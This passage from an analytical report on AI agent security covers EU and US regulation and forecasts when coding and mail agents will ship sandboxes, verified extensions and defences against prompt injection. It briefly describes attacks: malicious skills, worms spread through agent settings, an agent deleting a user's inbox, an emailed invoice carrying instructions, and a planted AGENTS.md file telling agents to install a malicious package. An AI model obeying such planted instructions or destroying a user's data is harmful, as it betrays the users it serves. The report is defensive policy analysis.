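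Browsers with built-in AI agents could be an exception. The maker of an ordinary browser will be able to assess its own product if it follows an official European standard, but *AI Agents Under EU Law* (Nannini, Smith and colleagues, 2026) notes that the standard's drafters excluded browsers with AI agents. Without a standard to follow, the makers of these browsers would probably need an outside assessor.

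### Reporting now, defaults in December 2027

Manufacturers have had to report attacks since September 11, 2026, as scheduled, according to NCSC Ireland's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026). A company has 24 hours to send an early warning and 72 hours to send a full notification after it learns that attackers are exploiting a flaw in its product or that a severe incident has affected the product's security, according to the European Commission's *Cyber Resilience Act* page. It must also send a final report within 14 days of a fix for an exploited flaw, or within a month for a severe incident.

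The reporting duty also covers products already on the market. Someone tampered with the Claude Code extension on Cursor's marketplace about a month after the duty began, and that looks like the kind of event somebody should report. But the reports go to national response teams and the EU's cybersecurity agency rather than to customers, so they may not add to the public pressure that got Cline to act.

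The main duties, including secure defaults, start on December 11, 2027, more than five years after the Commission proposed the law. Manufacturers will then also have to publish information about the flaws they have fixed. Anthropic left the Plugin4Shell fix out of its release notes in June 2026. Under this rule, it would need a good reason to leave out a similar fix.

The standards that support the Cyber Resilience Act are arriving late for companies that want to prepare. *ETSI Proposes 17 Cybersecurity Standards to Support EU CRA* (Poireault, 2026) reports that the standards body ETSI put 17 of them up for approval in August 2026. The first standard, on general principles, was published on November 18, and more than 30 others are still in preparation, according to the European Commission's *First European standard published to support the Cyber Resilience Act*.

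Products already on the market by December 2027 come under the main rules only if the manufacturer later modifies them substantially, for example by changing their purpose or significantly raising their risks. Agents gain new abilities every few weeks, so most would soon meet that condition. But Orrick notes that a substantial change to an older product doesn't oblige the company to bring the whole product up to standard, so a vendor might argue that it can leave an old default unchanged.

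Fines for breaking the main requirements can reach €15 million or 2.5 percent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. A vendor with €10 billion in sales could therefore be fined €250 million, and if it saw a one-in-ten chance of that each year, the expected cost would be €25 million a year. In the invented example used earlier, treating euros as dollars, this would raise the yearly cost of not hardening during the race from $30 million to $55 million, still slightly below the $60 million cost of hardening. For a company that also expected to have to withdraw its product from the EU, hardening would cost less than not hardening.

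### Compensation for lost photos but not for stolen money

Fines go to governments, but the EU's revised Product Liability Directive lets injured people claim compensation. EU countries have until December 9, 2026 to write it into national law, and it applies to products that reach the market after that date.

The 1985 directive left it unclear whether software was a product. The new one includes software however the customer gets it, so it also covers agents that run entirely on a vendor's servers. A claimant has to prove that a defect caused damage, but not that the company was careless. The company can't use a license to exclude or limit this liability, so the five-dollar clause would have no effect on such a claim.

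A manufacturer can normally defend itself by showing that the defect probably didn't exist when it released the product, but not if the defect comes from software it still controls or from its failure to provide an update needed for safety. The manufacturer also can't reduce what it owes because a criminal exploited the flaw. If it broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent the kind of damage the victim suffered, the court presumes that the product was defective. From December 2027, a breach of the Cyber Resilience Act could therefore help a victim establish that a product was defective.

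The directive covers a much narrower range of harm. Individuals can claim for death, injury, damaged property and destroyed or corrupted data, but not for property or data used only for work. Financial loss or a breach of privacy isn't enough by itself. If an agent wipes a family's photos, the family may be able to claim the cost of recovering them. If it forwards their tax return to a stranger or sends their savings to a thief, they probably can't claim under the directive. A company can't use the directive to claim for records an agent erased.

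The directive also exempts free open-source software outside commercial activity. When OpenClaw deleted Summer Yue's inbox, it destroyed data, which is a kind of damage the directive covers. But the directive wouldn't have helped a European in the same position if nobody supplied the program commercially.

### An email agent that can read but not send

The EU's AI Act adds security duties mainly for AI systems it classifies as high-risk. It doesn't define agents, and Nannini and colleagues explain that the classification depends on what an agent is used for. An agent that screens job applications is high-risk, but the same agent summarizing meeting notes usually only has to meet transparency rules, such as telling people they are dealing with an AI.

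High-risk systems must resist outsiders' attempts to manipulate them. The draft security standard for these systems describes an email agent that needs to read messages but not send or delete them. Nannini and colleagues think the limit on the agent's permissions must be enforced outside the model. Such a limit would stop the agent from forwarding an invoice to a stranger. But an ordinary personal email assistant isn't high-risk, so its maker could ignore the standard.

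The high-risk duties were due to start in August 2026. In November 2025 the Commission proposed delaying them, to as late as December 2027 for uses such as hiring and August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. Most coding and office agents don't fall under these duties, so the delay hardly affects them. Manufacturers of high-risk agents will be able to meet the AI Act's security duties by meeting those of the Cyber Resilience Act, provided they document this.

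### Guidance and subpoenas in the United States

The US federal government relies mostly on voluntary measures for agent security. In January 2026 a center at the standards agency NIST asked companies and researchers how to secure agents, and in February it started an initiative to develop agent standards. Private companies are free to ignore the results, but NIST guidance can become binding in practice if a government buyer writes it into a contract or a court uses it to decide what reasonable care required.

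State AI laws have mostly focused on the largest models. California's SB 53, signed in 2025, requires the developers of these models to publish safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents. It doesn't require agents to run in a sandbox or have their own credentials. A state law with those requirements would be more like California's password ban than SB 53, and judging by that ban, a state could put such a law into force in two or three years.

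The FTC can act sooner because it needs no new law. In mid-October 2026 it confirmed that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI over possible violations of consumer protection law, according to CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026). It reportedly wanted documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. Later that month it demanded testimony from Anthropic executives, according to Axios' *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (2026). Anthropic said the investigation could be costly and force it to change the design of its models.

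A subpoena legally requires a company to answer questions, but it isn't a finding that the company did anything wrong. If the FTC follows its Passport case, it will compare what the companies promised with what they delivered. Anthropic's warning that auto mode is no security guarantee would be much easier to defend than its claim to have mitigated nearly every attack, but the warning doesn't make auto mode safer.

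The FTC has previously done more than hold companies to their promises. In 2013 it charged that the phone maker HTC had weakened Android's permission system, so that apps could record sound without the user's consent. HTC had to release patches and accept outside assessments for 20 years. A similar order against an agent vendor could require an enforced boundary, though the FTC would probably need a serious incident to justify one.

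### Would a rule have locked in the permission prompt?

If a legislature had required in early 2025 that a person approve every risky command, it would have required the weaker method, though the rule would have seemed sensible then and Claude Code would have complied. In Anthropic's test, the automatic checker that has since replaced most approval prompts blocked far more of the planted commands than people did.

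*Certifying Ghosts* (Mayoral-Vilches, 2026) makes a related objection to the Cyber Resilience Act. The paper praises the Act for requiring a process for assessing risks and fixing flaws rather than perfect software. But it argues that AI agents now find and exploit flaws so quickly that a product's security may have changed by the time anyone certifies it. It proposes that agents check compliance continuously.

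That objection applies more to certificates and standards than to the Act itself. Manufacturers have to keep their risk assessments current and test products regularly, and Orrick notes that repeating the same test isn't enough when new threats appear. A rule about results would also stay useful longer than one about methods. For example, a rule that an agent can't send files to an unapproved address would let the vendor replace its sandbox with something better, although someone would still have to decide what an approved address may be used for.

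### Who can afford to comply?

Small developers worry about the paperwork and about years of free updates. Tsai (2026), in *Cyber Resilience Act*, quotes a complaint from the developer Ron Elemans that companies must provide security updates for at least five years without raising the operating system requirements, and that this period restarts whenever someone buys a particular version. In a survey by the Linux Foundation and the security group OpenSSF, 66 percent of software producers were unfamiliar with the Act (cited in Greenbone, *The September 2026 CRA Deadline*, 2026).

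The Act lets a company support only its newest version if owners of older ones can switch without paying for the new version or for computer upgrades. A vendor that sells agents by subscription and updates them automatically should find the five-year rule easy to meet. Small companies can't be fined for missing the 24-hour reporting deadline. Organizations that support open-source projects without selling them have lighter duties and face no fines under the Act.

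The open-source exemption answers the objection but creates a security problem. OpenClaw has exposed control pages and partial sandboxing, yet it is the kind of project the Act was designed to exempt. A company that builds OpenClaw into a paid product would have to secure that product, but the law would not protect the many people who install the free version.

### Opening the store

Competition law can also force companies to loosen security controls. The EU's Digital Markets Act requires Apple to let iPhone users install apps from outside its own store. Apple has long argued that this makes phones less safe, and the Android figures partly support that claim. But the law allows safeguards that are strictly necessary and proportionate, and Apple still scans outside apps and can block them, as it does on the Mac.

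Agents' skills have so far come from marketplaces where almost anyone can publish, so there is no closed store for the law to open, and the conflict is more likely to arise over phones. In January 2026 the Commission began proceedings to specify how Google must give rival AI services the same access to Android features that its own Gemini has. This could give users a choice of assistants, but it could also let more companies' agents read and control other apps, which the phone's sandbox has prevented ordinary apps from doing since 2008. Google would be able to insist on safeguards, but it would have to show that they are there to protect users and not to shield Gemini from competition.

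## When agent platforms are likely to harden

The Cyber Resilience Act will require secure defaults in Europe from December 2027, but vendors may act sooner. Another way to estimate the date is to measure how long earlier platforms in PC history took to get from their first serious abuse to a safe default, then count forward from the first serious abuse of agents. The calculations and probabilities that follow are this report's own, and they rest on a few dates and a lot of judgment.

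### How long earlier platforms took

The interval for each protection starts in the month when the first attack that went on to affect many people appeared. It ends in the month when a company turned the protection on by default in a product or update that home users received. The last column shows how much the interval's length changes with other reasonable dates.

| Protection | Start | End | Lag in months | With other dates |
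|---|---|---|---|---|
| Windows firewall | Code Red, July 2001 | Windows XP SP2, August 2004 | 37 | 12, from Blaster |
| Autorun off for USB sticks | Conficker, November 2008 | Update for XP and Vista, February 2011 | 27 | 11, to Windows 7 |
| Block on Office macros from the internet | First Word macro virus, July 1995 | July 2022 | About 324 | 280, from Melissa |
| Check on Mac downloads | Flashback, September 2011 | Gatekeeper, July 2012 | 10 | 57, from a fake video program in October 2007 |
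| Android permissions on first use | DroidDream, March 2011 | Android 6.0, October 2015 | 55 | 62, from a text-message Trojan horse in August 2010 |
| Sandbox for web pages | Nimda, September 2001 | Chrome, September 2008 | 84 | 64, to Internet Explorer 7 on Vista |
| Sandbox for iPhone apps | No outside apps beforehand | App Store, July 2008 | None | None |

Some of these choices are easier to defend than others. The start date for Windows is Code Red because it was the first of the big worms to spread without anyone's help. The end date for macros is July 2022, when Microsoft restored its macro block after briefly rolling it back. DroidDream is the weakest match, because it also exploited flaws in Android that a better permission prompt would not have fixed. Chrome's date marks the release of the first browser with a full sandbox by default. Chrome had hardly any users in its first month,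 and it took years for most people to have a browser with a full sandbox.

The three Microsoft cases in the first rows show how much one slow case matters. Their lags are 27, 37 and 324 months, and the median, the middle value, is 37. The geometric mean multiplies the three and takes the cube root:

∛(27 × 37 × 324) = ∛323,676 ≈ 69 months

A forecaster who left out Office macros would expect change in 32 months, the geometric mean of the other two cases, which is less than half the estimate from all three.

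The median of all six lags is 46 months, and the geometric mean is 50. Using the dates in the last column instead raises the median to about 60 months. The iPhone has no lag to include because Apple sandboxed outside apps before anyone could abuse them, which shows that a platform can harden without a lag.

### A speed factor

Agents may go through the same course faster than PCs did. A speed factor, k, allows for that:

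forecast date = first serious abuse + lag / k

If k is 1, agents take as long as the earlier platforms. If k is 2, they take half as long.

The best starting point for agents is late January 2026, when attackers began publishing hundreds of malicious skills on ClawHub. Dividing a 37-month lag by k = 2 gives 18.5 months, or August 2027 counting from January. Counting from the first worm in Claude Code's hooks, in late April, would make every date three months later.

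| Lag | k = 1 | k = 2 | k = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 37 months, the median of the three Microsoft cases | February 2029 | August 2027 | November 2026 |
| 46 months, the median of all six cases | November 2029 | December 2027 | January 2027 |
| 69 months, the geometric mean of the Microsoft cases | October 2031 | December 2028 | July 2027 |
| 324 months, the Office macros | January 2053 | July 2039 | October 2032 |

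The earliest date in the table, November 2026, has already passed. *Agenten-Sandbox* (Cornelißen, 2026) compared the four best-known coding agents on October 8 and found the sandbox on by default in Codex and Cursor but off by default in Claude Code and GitHub Copilot. Because that is half of the agents rather than most, the date was wrong, though not by a wide margin.

k is likely to be above 1 because vendors update their agents every few days, they already know how to build a sandbox, and a sandbox spares users a lot of prompts. But npm could also update its software quickly, and it took 96 months after the July 2018 theft of developers' credentials to turn off install scripts. Relative to the 46-month median, that lag gives a k of about 0.5. Counting from the first npm worm, the lag was only ten months, which gives a k of almost 5. For agents, a value between 1 and 2 seems most plausible.

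Treating an optional sandbox as equivalent to SP2 would wrongly give a much higher k. GitHub made Copilot's sandbox for users' own computers generally available on October 7, 2026, a little over eight months after the attack on ClawHub. But a Copilot user has to type a command to turn the sandbox on, whereas SP2 turned on the firewall for everyone who installed it. Ignoring that difference and dividing the 37 months that Windows took by eight would suggest that agents move more than four times as fast.

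The fair comparison for an optional sandbox is the optional firewall in the original Windows XP, which went on sale three months after Code Red. Dividing those three months by the eight for agents gives a k below 0.4, so by that measure agents are hardening more slowly than PCs did. This doesn't prove much either, since Microsoft had written its firewall before Code Red appeared, but it does show that both intervals have to end at the same kind of event.

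### The cases with no end date

Six cases are very few, and all six come from platforms that eventually got the protection. Project Vail's *The Security Evolution of Core Technologies* has the same weakness. It argues that PCs, email, websites, messaging and search each became more secure as use and attacks grew, so AI should too. Those technologies did become more secure, but people still use them partly because they became safe enough. And although email services now encrypt most messages in transit and filter spam by default, they still deliver the phishing messages that start many break-ins.

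Some protections never became the default. Twenty-five years after Windows XP, an ordinary Windows program still starts with its user's full permissions. In *LLM predictions for 2026, shared with Oxide and Friends*, Willison (2026) called it "crazy" that installing a stranger's Python package still let that code steal or delete everything on the computer.

Unlike a geometric mean, a median can include lags that haven't ended, because they only have to count as longer than the others. With these two added, the eight lags in order are 10, 27, 37, 55, 84 and 324 months, and two that haven't ended. The median is about 70 months, halfway between 55 and 84. At k = 1, that moves the estimate from late 2029 to late 2031.

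The start dates are also chosen in hindsight. In 2001 nobody could know that Code Red would be the first of a series, and the attack that later seems decisive for agents may not have happened yet. If the agents' equivalent of Blaster comes in mid-2027, and vendors respond as quickly as Microsoft did after Blaster, the safe default will arrive in mid-2028, regardless of what happened on ClawHub.

Lastly, each lag in the table is for one protection, and a hardened platform needs several. The formula is therefore better for estimating when a single protection will become the default than when a platform will have all the protections it needs.

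### Five things that could happen by 2030

A forecast is useful only if people can later agree on whether it was right. The first four events below concern Claude Code, Codex, Copilot and Cursor, the four most used agents in Prasakis's survey. If other agents overtake them, the forecast applies to the four most used at the time.

- **Limits on writing and the network.** On a newly set-up Mac, at least three of the four agents can't run a command that changes files outside the project or contacts an unapproved address. Codex and Cursor come close to this already.
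- **Limits on reading as well.** At least three of the four also can't read files outside the project. This is the full isolation test for a hardened platform.
- **Verified and pinned extensions.** At least three of the four install an extension from their main marketplace only if its publisher is verified and its contents match the reviewed version.
- **Hardened in ordinary use.** More than half of all use of the four agents takes place on versions and settings that pass all four tests for a hardened platform.
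- **Structural protection against prompt injection.** A mail or browser agent with at least ten million users has a default rule, enforced outside the model, that stops a stranger's text from causing a payment, a message to a new recipient or a similar action.

| Event | By end of 2027 | By end of 2028 | By end of 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limits on writing and the network | 50% | 70% | 90% |
| Limits on reading as well | 10% | 25% | 50% |
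| Verified and pinned extensions | 15% | 30% | 55% |
| Hardened in ordinary use | 3% | 10% | 30% |
| Structural protection against prompt injection | 5% | 12% | 30% |

Limits on file writes and network access have the best chance because only one more vendor has to act. GitHub (2026) previewed Copilot's sandbox in June, and it was ready for general use four months later. Turning it on by default is an obvious next step. The technology isn't a big obstacle on macOS, where all four agents use Apple's built-in sandbox. Windows is harder. Cornelißen notes that Copilot's network limits there work only if programs respect the proxy settings, and Claude Code has no sandbox on native Windows.

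Anthropic could also decide that its automatic checker makes a default sandbox unnecessary. This possibility is the main reason the estimate for 2027 is no higher than 50 percent.

None of the four agents limits reading to the project folder. In Claude Code, even a sandboxed command can by default read the keys people use to log in to servers, according to Cornelißen. Cursor can also read files outside the project without asking. Anthropic documents a setting that blocks sandboxed commands from reading home folders outside the working directories, so the code for a stricter rule already exists. But people rarely notice that an agent can read too much, while a tool that can't find its settings file fails at once. Windows never imposed such a limit on ordinary programs. The even chance by the end of 2030 is roughly what the formula gives for a lag of 46 to 70 months at the pace of PCs.

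Securing extensions requires checking pinned plugins properly and verifying publishers. The Plugin4Shell flaw showed in September that four agents were not checking pinned plugins properly. Digital Matters reports that Claude Code fixed this in version 2.1.179 and Codex in version 0.146.0, so vendors can make this change quickly. Verifying publishers is slower because somebody has to check identities, and the marketplaces have grown by letting almost anyone publish. Apple and Google could require registration because they controlled how apps got onto phones, but this is harder to enforce for skills because a skill is a folder that anyone can copy.

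### From a default to ordinary use

The estimate for ordinary use comes partly from the others. By the end of 2030, limits on reading have a 50 percent chance and verified extensions 55 percent. If the two were unrelated, the chance of both would be 27.5 percent. But the same attacks and the same laws would encourage vendors to adopt both, so about 38 percent is more realistic. The other tests are easier to pass once those two are in place. If most use then follows in four out of five such cases, the result is:

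0.38 × 0.8 ≈ 0.30

New security defaults should reach most users faster for agents than they did for Windows, because many agents update automatically. But users keep loosening the settings. Anthropic found in June 2026 that the share of Claude Code's terminal users with rules that skip some permission prompts was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks. It also found that a quarter of interactive sessions already started with no checks.

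People also don't feel a strong need for a sandbox. Of the 35 people in Prasakis's survey who had never used one, nine said the benefit didn't seem worth the effort. Those who had used one wanted it to be "nearly invisible". If a default sandbox interferes with work, it will soon have a popular setting that turns it off. Codex already has a setting, nicknamed "yolo", that does this.

The estimates for prompt injection are lower because no PC protection provides a model for defending against it. FIDES stopped attacks in tests but made many ordinary tasks fail, and a mass-market assistant has to read and reply to strangers' messages. The *FMF Issue Brief on Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents* (2026), from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group set up by leading AI companies, says developers still have "ongoing work" to do against prompt injection. It expresses more confidence in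 the companies that deploy agents, which can already use sandboxes and restrict permissions.

Even so, the event happens if just one large product adopts such a design. Microsoft developed FIDES and runs one of the world's biggest mail services. A limited version, which asks the user before an agent that has read a stranger's email writes to somebody new, could arrive well before a general solution.

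### Hosted, business and self-run agents

The averages hide large differences between kinds of agent.

| Kind of agent | What would count | End of 2027 | End of 2028 | End of 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hosted on the vendor's servers | The agent's code runs in an enforced sandbox by default | Already usual | Already usual | Already usual |
| Managed by a business | Most large companies that use coding agents force a sandbox on centrally | 25% | 45% | 75% |
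| Self-run and open-source | A new installation of the most used one passes the full isolation test | 10% | 20% | 40% |

The sandbox around a hosted agent protects the vendor and the user's computer, but not a mailbox the user has connected. A person who moves all their work to a hosted agent avoids the Windows 95 problem, in which any program they ran could access the whole computer. But an emailed invoice containing malicious instructions could still make the agent misuse the mailbox.

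Businesses can tighten an agent's security before the vendor changes anything. OpenAI's *Running Codex safely* describes how the company does this for its own staff. A central file allows only the two sandboxed modes, so employees can't choose full access. A network policy allows expected addresses, blocks some others and requires approval for unfamiliar ones. Claude Code has similar central settings, including one that prevents it from starting if the sandbox isn't working.

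Few companies have OpenAI's expertise or its reasons for caution, and Tevora's poll found that many put AI innovation ahead of security. But large companies face questions about security from insurers, auditors and European customers. An administrator also only has to change the setting once.

Self-run agents will probably be the last to harden. OpenClaw has no revenue at stake, the Cyber Resilience Act mostly exempts it, and no company can push an update to every copy. People who run agents at home also often choose cheaper or local models. *External sandboxes for coding agents* (Willison, 2026) describes these models as more prone to mistakes and more vulnerable to prompt injection.

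That article, from November, also shows how easy isolation could become. It presents three prototypes that leave the agent on the user's computer but run its commands on a separate Linux system, which can access only the folders the user chooses and has no network access unless the user allows it. The simplest takes two commands to start. A proxy can add passwords to approved requests without exposing them to the agent. If an open-source project adopted a similar design by default, the estimate for self-run agents would be far too low. OpenClaw began scanning skills within weeks of the first attacks, so a volunteer project can move fast.

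### How an incident or a rule would change the numbers

The estimates already include some chance of a major incident or a legal ruling that requires sandboxing. The table shows what they would become if either happened by the end of 2027. A major incident means an attack or accident with all five features of the Blaster worm, including spreading by itself and having an easy fix. A ruling means a binding decision by a European regulator or court that "secure by default" requires a sandbox around an agent.

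| Event, by end of 2028 | Current estimate | After a major incident | After a binding rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limits on writing and the network | 70% | 85% | 95% |
| Limits on reading as well | 25% | 40% | 55% |
| Verified and pinned extensions | 30% | 55% | 40% |
| Hardened in ordinary use | 10% | 20% | 20% |
| Structural protection against prompt injection | 12% | 25% | 15% |

The chance of such an incident by the end of 2027 is perhaps 40 percent. The estimates have to be consistent with that. For limits on reading, the figure without an incident, x, follows from:

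0.4 × 40% + 0.6 × x = 25%, so x = 15%

In other words, a quiet 2027 should lower the estimate from 25 to 15 percent, even though nothing would seem to have happened.

The kind of incident matters as much as its size. A poisoned plugin that reached millions of people would do most to make platforms secure their extensions, and a worm that spread from mailbox to mailbox would do most to make them protect against prompt injection. Regulation would have its largest effect on isolation, because an inspector can test it in a few minutes. It would have less effect on extensions, because the Act may not cover a free skill written in plain English, and it can't require a cure for prompt injection because nobody has one.

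A rule could also backfire if vendors responded by giving only their European customers a safer default. Most software companies prefer to maintain one version, but Apple already allows third-party app stores on iPhones in the EU and not in the United States.

### What other forecasters expect

Published forecasts mostly predict attacks and spending, not defaults. The research company Gartner is the most prolific source.

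| Published by Gartner | Forecast | By |
|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | AI agent abuse behind 25 percent of companies' data breaches | 2028 |
| March 2026 | More than half of large organizations using AI security platforms | 2028 |
| April 2026 | A major security incident each year in 15 percent of companies' generative AI applications, up from 3 percent in 2025 | 2029 |
| August 2026 | Access-control weaknesses and prompt injection behind more than half of successful attacks on agents | 2029 |

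The oldest forecast, reported in Intelligent CXO's *By 2028, a quarter of enterprise breaches will be traced back to* (2024), looks too high. Mandiant's investigators did not consider 2025 a year in which AI directly caused breaches, so agents would have to go from causing almost none to causing a quarter of all breaches in about three years. Gartner's April forecast (2026) is more moderate. A rise from 3 to 15 percent in four years is growth of about 50 percent a year, which would give vendors more incidents to respond to each year but not necessarily one large enough to force a change.

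In August, Gartner (2026) also forecast that spending on securing AI would rise from $2.8 billion in 2026 to $4.8 billion in 2027 and $7.7 billion in 2028. This is consistent with its March forecast that most large organizations will buy AI security platforms (Gartner, 2026). Gartner sells advice to the companies that make and buy these products, so it gains from a growing market. More importantly, even if customers buy protection separately, agents may still not come with it. PC owners bought antivirus software for years while the Windows firewall was off, and the antivirus industry gave Microsoft one less reason to secure Windows quickly.

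Willison's predictions are easier to score because they were for 2026, which is almost over. One was that "we're finally going to solve sandboxing" that year. It was right about the tools available but wrong about what people use. The tools have improved a great deal, and all four leading coding agents now include a sandbox. But in November Willison was still writing that many people give agents full access and hope for the best, and was offering prototypes as a remedy.

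The other was a "Challenger disaster" for coding agents, named after the space shuttle that exploded in 1986 after NASA had grown used to a known danger. Willison described the worst version as a worm that uses prompt injection to infect computers and adds itself to the victim's Python or npm packages. The worms of April and August did spread through npm packages and start from coding agents' settings, but they were ordinary programs that did not need prompt injection. Willison had also admitted that he predicted a headline-grabbing prompt injection attack every six months and that none had come, which is a good reason to keep the estimated chance of a major incident below one half.

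Others expect that worm soon. In August, Miessler suggested in *I'm Worried About a Prompt Injection Worm* that attackers may already be collecting email addresses and other ways to reach agents, but waiting to attack until enough people have connected an agent to their mail. Miessler thought that could happen in late 2026 or early 2027, when freely available models would also have caught up with the best commercial ones of the summer. There is no evidence of such a list, but the argument about waiting makes sense because an attack on a few thousand mailboxes would warn everyone else.

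Hooked on Mnemonics' *Agentic AI Security* makes a similar point about density. The Morris worm, which spread through much of the early internet in 1988, depended on exposed services, trust between machines and many connections among them. Agents have the trust and the ability to act, but not enough of them are in contact with one another yet. The author believes agents are replaying the history of computer security on a "compressed timeline" and are now at the MS-DOS stage. This is an argument for a high k, though the author doesn't say how compressed the timeline is.

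Second Thoughts disputes that agents will end up secure. If nobody knows how to make an AI system secure even in principle, PC history can't be used to predict when agents will be secure, and a larger k only means they reach a still-unsafe state sooner. The essay quotes a Google security director, who hoped only that "the everyday user doesn't really worry about it that much". It also accepts that developers now detect and block attacks much better than in 1995.

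The two views apply to different rows of the forecast, so they conflict less than they seem to. Isolation and signed extensions are old problems with known solutions, so the compressed history is a reasonable guide to them. On prompt injection, Second Thoughts has the better argument, and the forecast of 30 percent by 2030 mainly reflects the chance that one or two big products adopt partial rules. Vendors will have to choose how much to restrict their agents, and most have so far restricted them only lightly.

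### Signs to watch

Several events would justify changing the estimates before any of the deadlines. All the figures are for the end of 2028.

| Sign | Estimate it would change |
|---|---|
| Copilot or Claude Code turns on its sandbox by default | Limits on writing and the network, from 70% to near certainty |
| A leading agent replaces its sandbox with an automatic checker | The same estimate, from 70% down to 50% |
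| A new installation of any of the four can't read outside the project | Limits on reading, from 25% to 40% |
| The EU postpones the duties due in December 2027 | Limits on reading, from 25% to 20% |
| A main marketplace turns away unverified publishers | Verified and pinned extensions, from 30% to 45% |
| The share of sessions with no checks falls below 10 percent | Hardened in ordinary use, from 10% to 15% |
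| That share rises above 40 percent | Hardened in ordinary use, from 10% to 5% |
| A big mail service adds an agent that tracks where its data came from | Structural protection against prompt injection, from 12% to 40% or more |

Most of these would appear in release notes and documentation on the day they happened. The share of sessions with no checks is harder to track, because only the vendor knows it. Anthropic published its figure while promoting a new feature and has no obligation to publish another.

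Small discoveries can also show where attackers are heading. On October 22, 2026, the company Forever Security reported finding a file named AGENTS.md in a customer's Downloads folder (David, 2026, *AGENTS.md in Downloads*). Coding agents look for files with that name and treat them as instructions. This one contained instructions to install a malicious npm package. Forever Security says it stopped the agent before any code ran but couldn't find out how the file had got there. In its own tests, similar files hijacked both Codex and Claude Code.

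One planted file on one computer doesn't change any of the estimates. If investigators find such files on hundreds of computers, the estimated chance of a major incident should rise above 40 percent, because an attacker can get a file into someone's Downloads folder without stealing a developer's account, and can reach people who don't use npm.
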